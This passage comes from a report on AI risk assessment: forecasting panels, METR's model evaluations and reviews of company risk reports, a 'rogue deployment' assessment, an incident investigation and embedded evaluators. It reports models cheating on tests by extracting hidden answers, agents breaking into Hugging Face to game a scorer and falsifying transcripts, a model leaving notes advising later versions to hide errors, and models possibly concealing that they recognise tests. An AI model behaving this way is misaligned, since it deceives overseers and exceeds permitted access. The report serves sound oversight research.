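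He proposed running a new trial of several models about every six months to check whether the quicker benchmarks were still reliable. The mid-2025 trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and took four people more than a year. He thought skilled organisers were harder to find than money, and noted that most of the costs are fixed, so adding another model is fairly cheap.

Such a schedule would suit models that a company runs on its own servers better than models that people can download. If a trial finds a danger after release, the company can tighten the safeguards on a model it hosts, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. The METR author also wanted companies to build safeguards before a trial showed the need for them, because safeguards take months to develop.

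### How forecasting panels work

A survey is quicker and cheaper than a laboratory trial, and it can be used to collect predictions about future years. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a non-profit, runs the best-known panels on AI. It mainly recruits specialists in the subject and superforecasters, who are people of any profession whose predictions in earlier tournaments were unusually accurate.

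The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) as its main panel. According to FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, LEAP includes more than 330 computer scientists, people from the AI industry, economists and policy specialists, as well as 60 superforecasters. FRI also surveys members of the public. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, recommended $1,071,000 over two years to create LEAP, as part of its work on potential risks from advanced AI.

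FRI sends the panel a new set of questions every month. For each question, panellists estimate either the probability of an event or a quantity, such as a benchmark score. For a quantity, they may give a middle estimate with a lower and an upper value to show how uncertain they are. They can also explain their reasoning, and Karger, Murphy and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.7 million words of these explanations.

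FRI usually reports the median, the middle forecast when all are placed in order. A few extreme answers hardly move it, but a policymaker who reads only the median won't see how much the experts disagree or how uncertain each of them is. Karger and colleagues found that roughly half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between people and the other half from each person's own uncertainty.

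Researchers score a forecast once the outcome is known. For yes-or-no questions, the standard measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability (from 0 to 1) and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better.

Suppose Ana and Ben forecast whether each of two AI models will pass a test by December. Ana gives both a 90% chance, while Ben gives the first 60% and the second 40%. Only the first passes. Ana scores (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 on the first and (0 − 0.9)² = 0.81 on the second, an average of 0.41. Ben scores 0.16 on both. Lower scores are better, so someone who answered 50% both times, scoring 0.25, would also have beaten Ana. Compared with answering 50%, her confident mistake raised her score more than her confident success lowered it.

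FRI has used a related measure, called an s-score, to score forecasts of quantities. It rewards forecasters for giving ranges that are both accurate and informative. A very wide range will probably contain the answer but is of little use, and a narrow one is useful only if it is roughly right.

Expert surveys are useful only if the question is clear. In one LEAP survey, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) described several scenarios for AI progress by 2030 and asked what share of the panel would eventually choose each as the best match for what had happened. It then reported the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. An expected share is not a probability, since someone who expects a quarter of the panel to choose "rapid progress" may be almost certain that most will choose something else. Readers pointed out the error in November 2025, and FRI revised its report.

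### Forecasts against results

FRI tested how well forecasters could predict the outcome of Hong's trial. Before anyone knew the results, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of each group in the trial would complete the core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
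|---|---|---|
| Virologists (median forecast) | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters (median forecast) | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters (median forecast) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters' predictions were the most accurate and the virologists' the least. One explanation is that people who have done this work for years forget how hard it is for a beginner. But the ranking is uncertain because the groups were small and none of the differences between them was statistically significant. The virologists also expected the smallest proportional benefit from AI, an increase of about a third in the success rate, while the superforecasters expected the rate to double. The virologists may prove more accurate on that question, since Hong's pooled estimate was a factor of 1.42.

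Parry and colleagues also asked how likely people were to cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 or does $1 trillion of damage. The median forecast was 0.3%. Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell to 0.2%.

These risk figures deserve much less trust than the forecasts of the trial. In the first survey, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Scoring the forecasts will not show who was right either. If no such outbreak happens in 2028, a forecast of 1% will get a Brier score of 0.0001 and a forecast of 0.005% will get a score of almost exactly zero. That difference is negligible, although the two forecasts imply very different policies.

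The forecasters' conditional answers may be more useful to a government. Parry and colleagues asked them to estimate the risk of an outbreak if a repeat of the trial with newer models found that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it. The median estimate rose to 0.7%. Officials could use answers like this to decide which trial result would justify stricter rules before they know whom the result will suit.

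In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute compared expert forecasts with recent benchmark scores in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* and said that the median expert seemed to be substantially underestimating progress. In the laboratory trial, by contrast, most forecasters had expected too much from AI, so it would be a mistake to correct every expert forecast in the same direction. The benchmark results give more reason to expect faster gains on tasks that resemble benchmarks than in physical work.

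Long-range forecasts are even harder to correct, because nobody can score them yet. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The institute's definition requires a system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The experts' errors on benchmarks suggest that 2050 may be too late, but they don't show by how much, because a model can do very well on a benchmark without being able to do a whole job.

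Forecasts about the next laboratory trial would be easier to check. After seeing the 2025 results, Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected about 7% of the AI group to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. In a group the size of Hong's, 7% would be five or six people.

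## Evaluation organisations that test models and review company risk reports

Evaluation organisations work much faster than the organisers of laboratory trials, typically testing a new model for a few days or weeks. Some also review the developer's written case that its models are safe enough. METR has published a good deal about how it does both, including the terms on which companies give it access.

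### From ARC to METR

METR began as a team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit in California. OpenAI gave the team early access to GPT-4 to test whether the model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown without human help. OpenAI reported in its system card that the model was ineffective at these tasks. But ARC could not train the model further, and it did not have the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts. OpenAI acknowledged that ARC would need to do further training and test the released version to make a reliable judgement.

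The team announced in September 2023 that it would leave ARC, and it became a separate non-profit under its present name that December, according to METR's publications list, *Updates*.

Outside evaluators still had limited access to models in 2024. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the models METR has evaluated. After GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude in March 2023, the next entry is GPT-4o in August 2024, almost 17 months later. By then the public had been using GPT-4o for nearly three months. METR's report on the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out four months after that model's release. Of the three reports METR published in 2024, only the one on OpenAI's o1-preview came out on the day of the model's release.

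By September 2026 the list had 15 entries. Twelve were partnerships with OpenAI or Anthropic on their own models. The other three covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which METR tested without the companies' involvement. Anyone can download those models, but evaluators need an invitation to test an unreleased commercial model.

### The steps of a pre-release evaluation

The evaluator and the developer first agree on confidentiality. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, under a standard non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's summary before publication because METR had received sensitive information. METR had accepted the same condition in November 2025, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

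The developer then provides access. For Sol, OpenAI supplied the final version of the model and a "railfree" version, apparently without the usual safeguards. METR could read the model's raw reasoning. It also received a guide to setting up Codex, OpenAI's software for running the model as a programming agent, and updated answers to a questionnaire from an earlier assessment.

METR next tests the model on a set of software tasks, using a program that runs the model's commands and returns the results. The evaluators then check whether the successes are genuine, because a model can pass an automatic test without doing the task.

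Evaluators can build on earlier evaluations. METR had already concluded that small improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to make a model dangerous by automating AI research or by spreading copies of itself. It therefore asked whether GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was more than a small improvement. The model's time horizon was on trend at about 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, and METR found no other change that mattered to the risk. This approach saves a lot of work, but any mistake in the earlier evaluation carries over into the later one.

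The evaluator drafts a summary and sends it to the company. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check the Sol draft for confidential information and leave its safety conclusions alone. METR says the review led to no changes in its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight that the public could rely on.

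Evaluators usually publish their findings at or near the model's release. METR's summary for Claude Opus 5.5 is dated 22 September 2026, the day Anthropic launched the model. The company has already decided to release the model by then, so customers and officials can learn from the summary but cannot use it to object beforehand.

### When the model cheats

METR could not reliably measure Sol's time horizon because the model cheated too often. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software.

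The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts. Its standard rule is to count them as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval: 5 to 40 hours). Discarding them raised the estimate to 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours), with an upper end of more than five years of full-time work. Counting them as successes raised it past 270 hours, about 24 times the lowest estimate. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) pointed out that these figures do not describe how long the model can keep running.

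An invented example shows how much the rule matters. METR finds the 50% point by fitting a curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model completes eight of ten four-hour tasks without cheating. On ten 16-hour tasks, it completes three without cheating, completes three by cheating and fails four.

| Treatment of the three cheating attempts | Success rate on 16-hour tasks | Time horizon |
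|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 3 of 10 | about 9.5 hours |
| Discard | 3 of 7 | about 12.6 hours |
| Count as successes | 6 of 10 | about 28 hours |

Three attempts out of 20 are enough to triple the estimate. The last figure is also longer than any task in the example, so it comes from extending the curve past the data. METR has the same problem with Sol because 270 hours is far beyond the range in which it considers its tasks reliable.

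Each of the rules has a drawback. A model that cheats might have been able to do the task honestly, so counting every cheating attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting these attempts as successes gives credit for finding faults in a test, which is a skill but little evidence that the model can do research. Discarding them can bias the results, because models don't cheat at random, and it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR also thinks that the wording of its prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the evaluators can influence the result before they score anything.

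Although its own measurement failed, METR still judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. METR relied instead on the long-term trend in AI and on other benchmark scores, which came from OpenAI, the company under assessment.

### Reviewing a company's own case

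A risk report is a developer's written argument, with evidence, about how much risk its models pose. Somewhat like a referee for a scientific paper, the reviewer checks whether the evidence supports each claim and whether the claims together support the conclusion.

METR (2025) published its first such review in October 2025. It covered a pilot report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see which confidential passages would be withheld from the public.

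METR (2026) issued two versions of its March 2026 review of the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6. One assessed the report as Anthropic had published it in February, and the other assessed a revised text that Anthropic had since sent. This arrangement lets a company fix mistakes in its report while keeping them on record.

METR's most critical review, published in May 2026, examined the section of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger that AI could automate research and development. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 could not replace the company's entry-level researchers and that AI research was a good early indicator for other fields. It concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research in any field was very low.

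Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's tests of independent work that the tests could no longer rule much out, so the first step rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes the survey's flaws. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as less than a 50% chance, so an employee who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 49%.

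Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer, but after contacting them, Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR thought this could bias the result, although it saw no reason to suspect strong pressure. One of the five had never directly said that the chance was below 50%. The survey's wording may also have encouraged staff to play down the model's abilities, because one table covered abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

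METR also doubted that people can judge how much AI helps them. In its own 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them 19% slower. They overestimated AI's help, whereas METR feared that the survey's wording would lead respondents to underestimate it, so it is hard to say whether Anthropic's result was too high or too low.

Better survey questions would not have fixed the whole argument, because AI might speed up research dramatically even if it cannot fully automate it. METR gave the example of AI systems that write the code, run the experiments and analyse the results while people choose the direction. It also wanted Anthropic to argue for the claim that AI research is an early indicator for other fields. METR thought this was probably true but had seen no explicit case for it.

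METR found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion, and said it would probably have disagreed with that conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports of the model automating any important field. This evidence appeared after the model's release, so although it suggests that Anthropic was right about the risk, it could not have informed the decision to release the model.

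METR expected Anthropic to respond by making clear that one employee had never directly answered the main question and by adding the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements. A second version of the review took these corrections into account and dropped two of METR's objections. The main verdict stayed the same because the corrections improved the reporting of the survey but did not make the survey itself any stronger.

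The timing also limited what the review could achieve. METR began on 6 March, sent Anthropic its list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and published on 8 May. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and neither the section nor the review applied to it.

Anthropic published its next risk report, at 186 pages, in August 2026. A security blogger's commentary, also called *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), noted that the company had raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The company still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with noticeably less confidence. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, could have requested an outside review, but the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report*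 that it had not done so when the report appeared.

METR nevertheless published a review of the misalignment section on 20 October and one of the automated research section on 5 November. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the report's methods that autumn but affirmed that the risk was low. If so, METR had again accepted Anthropic's rating while doubting how the company reached it.

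Companies and critics can easily misuse such a verdict by quoting only the agreement or only the objections. The objections are more informative about the next model, because the reassuring evidence from outside may not be available when a company decides whether to release that model.

### Assessing four companies at once

Pre-release tests and reviews of risk reports mostly concern particular models. But developers also use models internally, sometimes before anyone outside the company knows they exist. METR therefore assessed whole companies for its *Frontier Risk Report*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the assessment, which covered 16 February to 16 March 2026.

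Each company let METR test its most capable internal model and read the model's raw reasoning. Each also shared non-public information about what the model could do, how staff used and monitored AI agents, and the pace of progress. METR combined this with system cards, its own tests of public models, and the findings of an employee who had worked inside Anthropic.

The aim was to find out whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR considered whether the agents had the means to do this, whether they might have a motive, and whether the companies' safeguards left them an opportunity. It concluded that they plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could withstand serious efforts to stop it. It expected this to change substantially within months.

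METR then wrote the private reports and the public version described earlier. The companies did not have the right to approve the public version. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made small changes for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments.

METR was frank about what it had conceded in return:

- Until it approved the use of its non-public information, any company could leave without the public being told.
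- Companies could remove or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned this only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions.
- METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment.
- It tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies.

METR said that its work depends on good relationships with the companies, and that this affected the design of the process and smaller decisions. For instance, it set a fairly high bar for objecting to a redaction.

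The right to leave silently is probably the most serious of these concessions. All four named companies stayed to the end, but readers cannot know whether another started and dropped out. The right can matter even if no company uses it, because an assessor who knows that a company may leave has a reason to avoid upsetting it. The omitted claims are harder to judge. METR singled out unflattering ones, and readers cannot check whether it would have been as strict with flattering claims, though any careful author leaves out weak points that don't affect the conclusion.

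The lack of comparisons also makes METR's conclusion less useful to customers, investors and regulators, who would like to know which of the four companies had the weakest safeguards. Because the conclusion covers the companies as a group, it draws no more attention to the worst performer than to the best.

### Control over conclusions and control over evidence

Even so, METR gained an important freedom in the four-company assessment, because no participant could stop it from publishing a conclusion that the participant disliked. METR did not have this freedom in all its work. Anthropic had a general right to veto the May review of its risk report, although it used neither that right nor its right to redact. METR also needed OpenAI's approval for the Sol summary in June, three months after the period covered by the four-company assessment.

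Companies have kept much more control over the evidence. METR's next large assessment, which ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026, looked only at how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It produced METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

Anthropic gave METR scores for unreleased models, historical figures on the efficiency of its algorithms, data on computing power and about 15 interviews with key staff, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR had recommended in May that Anthropic track some of these measures and rely less on surveys. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that employees estimated in an informal poll that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but that METR treated the poll as very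 weak evidence.

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. The public saw much less, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Under the agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose how much access it had received, that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR told readers that the findings did depend on it, and acknowledged that the public would have to trust its judgement more than was ideal.

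Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduced. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing what was driving the speed-up would show other developers how to achieve it, which would make the risks worse.

The argument about risk is reasonable, but redaction would suit Anthropic commercially anyway, and Anthropic alone decided how much to redact. A reader with legal powers and a duty of confidentiality could check the redactions without informing rival companies. Mowshowitz suggested that Congress should obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary.

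### Do the evaluations mainly serve the companies?

Some observers suspect that voluntary evaluations benefit developers more than the public. A company chooses when to invite an assessor and what to show, and it gains credibility from the evaluation. Infobae noted that METR investigated Anthropic while the company was preparing to sell shares on the stock market. McCandlish said the work had begun earlier in the year because Anthropic expected progress to speed up. The investigation's main finding is awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive had just called for a slower pace, but investors might welcome it.

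One reader of METR's newsletter summed up the complaint about the four-company assessment: "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." This describes the bargaining position fairly, since METR depends on invitations and cannot delay a release, whatever it finds.

The dispute over Sol was about substance. METR had seen the model cheat and conceal misbehaviour, and OpenAI had shared incidents from its internal use. METR took this as a reassuring sign about OpenAI's ability to catch more dangerous tendencies, because the faults were fairly obvious and OpenAI's monitoring had found some of them. METR added that it might worry more if later models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to hide them.

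Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* questioned whether METR should have spent so much of a short summary reassuring readers. It cited a result from Apollo Research, which also had early access to Sol. Apollo found that Sol was far less likely than GPT-5.5 to write in its reasoning that it was being tested. Sol may have been worse at recognising tests, or it may have recognised them just as often without writing it down. In the second case, its good behaviour in a test would be weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

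METR's inference has a gap even without Apollo's result. Catching obvious misbehaviour shows that a company can detect that kind, but it is weaker evidence that the company would catch a model trying harder to avoid detection, which is the case METR most wants to rule out.

Apollo's finding is a good argument for giving evaluators deeper access, which Apollo has since sought by working inside OpenAI. An evaluator who sees only a model's answers and written reasoning will struggle to tell whether the model failed to notice a test or noticed it without saying so. Knowing how the model was trained would help, particularly whether the developer penalised it for writing certain things. METR credited OpenAI with avoiding this kind of training, but nobody can confirm that by testing the finished model. METR also said that a traditional pre-release evaluation cannot establish whether models are merely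 getting better at avoiding detection.

The investigation of Anthropic shows how much an evaluator's access can change a result. The system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 had put the speed-up in the company's progress at 1.7 times. METR's comparable estimate was 1.9, which Infobae reports was higher because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. An outsider with only the public models would have missed part of the acceleration. But this was also the assessment from which the company removed the most evidence. Deeper access lets evaluators learn more, but unless the rules on redaction also change, the public has to take more of the findings on trust.

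METR's defenders can point to its published statements that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, that Sol cheated more than any public model it had tested in the same way, and that companies had restricted what it could publish. An organisation that existed to reassure the public would be unlikely to say any of this. METR also describes much of its work as a trial run to establish what a good outside assessment should contain before anyone makes one compulsory. After the Sol evaluation, it argued that working this out is easier without the friction of a formal oversight relationship.

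Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* takes up that idea and recommends the four-company assessment as a model for what Congress should require. A law would settle the critics' main objection to that assessment, which is that a company can leave if it dislikes the results. Congress would also have to write rules on who decides what is redacted. Which claims an assessor feels able to make would still depend on whether it needed the company's goodwill to get its next piece of work.

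## Incident investigations and assessors working inside companies

Evaluators who test a model learn how it behaves in situations they thought of in advance, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Incident investigators start from something a model has already done. They can show that a kind of behaviour is possible and reconstruct how it happened, but they can't infer from a single case how often it occurs. They also depend on the company for most of the records. Assessors who work inside a company for weeks or months may have a better chance of noticing problems before an incident, but they also depend on its cooperation.

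### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outsiders examine the agents' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit. Greenblatt worked under a contract with METR. They published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

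The investigators agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July and started that evening. They had planned two days at the company's offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August, which brought the total to six. METR took no payment, in line with its usual policy, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, worth about $400,000 by METR's estimate.

OpenAI mainly supplied the contents of a message board that the agents had improvised, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, each showing one agent's actions and raw written reasoning. The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and could ask for more data, but they could not search the company's systems themselves.

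The return visits greatly improved the evidence. OpenAI had assembled the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. This method was bound to overrepresent agents that attacked Hugging Face, so the sample was a poor guide to how many had not taken part. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI added 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the message board, whether or not they joined the attack. To check how complete this set was, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that wrote each one. They estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

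OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 had used the board, and roughly 700 took part in the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

Wijk and colleagues traced the agents' motives to the test itself. Each task required an agent to break into a program through one specified flaw. The test's designers estimate that they had unintentionally made this impossible in 30–40% of the tasks. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for another way to get a passing score. They had worked out how to produce the correct answer, but they believed an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for getting it by a forbidden route. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, and much less to steal solutions. OpenAI was not running any such check, so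 the agents could simply have submitted the answer.

The agents' written reasoning showed that they knew the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined because they expected it to help the group cheat and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. Some also risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others.

OpenAI had asked the investigators to consider whether the test contributed to the misbehaviour, and they found that it had. This makes the incident somewhat less alarming than an attack by agents seeking power or freedom. But agents will also be given impossible tasks in ordinary use, and fixing one test doesn't change their willingness to break rules together.

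### What the investigators could not check

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. One million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Three people reading ten hours a day on all six days would have read about 3.6 million tokens, perhaps one or two of the longer transcripts.

The investigators therefore left most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model METR had caught cheating in its June evaluation. About 5% of the agents in the incident also ran on Sol. The analysis agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case the analysis did not make clear that an agent's act was plainly malicious and deceptive. Wijk and colleagues found no instance of Sol lying to them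 but were not confident they would have noticed.

Another weakness of the records was that the agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts while testing ways to deceive the scorer. The falsifications the investigators found were obvious, but more skilful ones would have been harder to detect.

About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, which OpenAI had shut down and encrypted after the incident. The investigators could read what these agents had written but could not question the model or rerun it to test, for example, whether it would have joined the attack if its own task had been possible. They based their account of its motives largely on its written reasoning, which may not reflect everything that influenced its actions.

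The agreement also limited the investigation to a period OpenAI chose, from 26 June to 13 July, although agents had used unauthorised message boards since May and compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. It excluded the company's safeguards, its own inquiry and its planned remedies. The investigators also did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour.

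METR had included most of these questions about the agents in a proposal for incident investigations, which it published the day before reaching the agreement. A full inquiry, unlike the narrower one at OpenAI, would also try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's remedies dealt with the cause. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledged that a full inquiry could take weeks or months and that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

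In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). The investigators' report can neither support nor refute that figure.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the scope and terms. The private version had more than 100 quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one, so the investigators paraphrased others. They said that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions apart from these quotations and the cases marked in the text.

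The investigators also changed the structure, emphasis and tone in places after OpenAI commented. They stood by their conclusions but admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. The same concern had influenced METR's four-company assessment earlier in the year.

There is less evidence about investigations of incidents at Anthropic. METR's publications list, which runs to 5 November 2026, includes no investigation of an Anthropic incident. This is only weak evidence that METR has not completed one, because the list also omits the Hugging Face report.

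### From pledges to agreements

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works temporarily inside a developer, with access to internal systems, records and staff. OpenAI was already trying this when the Hugging Face investigators arrived. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each placed one researcher at OpenAI to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's own agents. They found several. OpenAI said it had since fixed those affecting its working safeguards, but the researchers had not verified this.

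CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the strict terms of the review. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the company's devices never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. The company could redact the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose that it had done so, so readers could not know whether anything was missing.

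In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies on a much larger scale. He said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September that his company would do the same and give evaluators "employee-like access". A few days later, OpenAI added that they should have "editorial independence".

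The companies were less generous in the negotiations that followed. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, mainly because they feared that trade secrets would reach competitors (The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). The companies and evaluators also discussed having company employees watch the assessors at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

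Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it already knew would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it would approve reports by new evaluators until they had established a working relationship. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports.

By mid-November, seven arrangements were public. Most of the assessors are non-profits or specialist AI firms, but Faculty is part of Accenture, a large consulting company.

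| Assessor | Developer | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| Faculty | Anthropic | Model tests, including adversarial ones | Less access and weaker publication rights than METR |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
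| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Four claims about models working against their developer | Four months; OpenAI selects the staff |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one large training run | Second assessment not yet agreed |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

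### METR and Accenture at Anthropic

Anthropic announced METR's access on 15 October. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explained that it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of the information would help malicious users or competitors. It wanted outsiders to see the information and publish reasoned conclusions, so that readers could rely on someone other than Anthropic.

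Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. It is also encouraging its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, UA.News reported.

Anthropic has no veto over METR's reports. It may redact only a few categories of information, and METR can publicly dispute those redactions without revealing their content. These terms are a large improvement on the OpenAI pilot. They also look better than the terms of METR's separate study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. That study ended two weeks later, and its terms allowed Anthropic to remove anything non-public.

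How much better this is depends on what the categories cover. In its announcement, Anthropic described information about computing power and training as commercially sensitive, and METR may need that information to explain how fast the company's models are improving. If the categories include it, a future report could lose much of the same evidence as the last one did, though METR would at least be free to object.

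Faculty and SecureBio have fewer rights. Anthropic named Faculty its first embedded evaluator in September, before they had worked out what Faculty could see or how it would report. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, has the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the current review, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. This is a sensible way to build trust with a new partner, but it also gives SecureBio a reason not to annoy Anthropic during the review.

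Anthropic's announcement lists independence among the qualities an evaluator needs, meaning that the evaluator owns no shares in the company and does not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part of this test because it takes no money from AI companies. Accenture is so large that Anthropic could pay it without making it financially dependent. But a consulting company may hope to win other work from the developer it assesses, and a rule about financial dependence would not cover that.

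### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI signed its agreements on 16 November. Apollo Research's is the most fully documented. Six of its researchers will spend four months examining four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developer's control.
- Demanding tests do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI used them internally.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

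Apollo will see relevant code and training data, records of what training rewarded, and versions of the models saved during training. Evaluators of finished products normally get none of this. OpenAI had already found that GPT-5.6 Sol, while in training, began leaving notes that advised later versions of itself to hide errors from users (UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*). With this access, Apollo can try to find out when such behaviour appeared and whether training rewarded it.

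The design follows Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which recommends that assessors try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims. A precise claim is easier to disprove than a general assurance that a model is safe. But the company has to agree to which claims, models and time periods are assessed, so assessors may not examine problems outside that scope.

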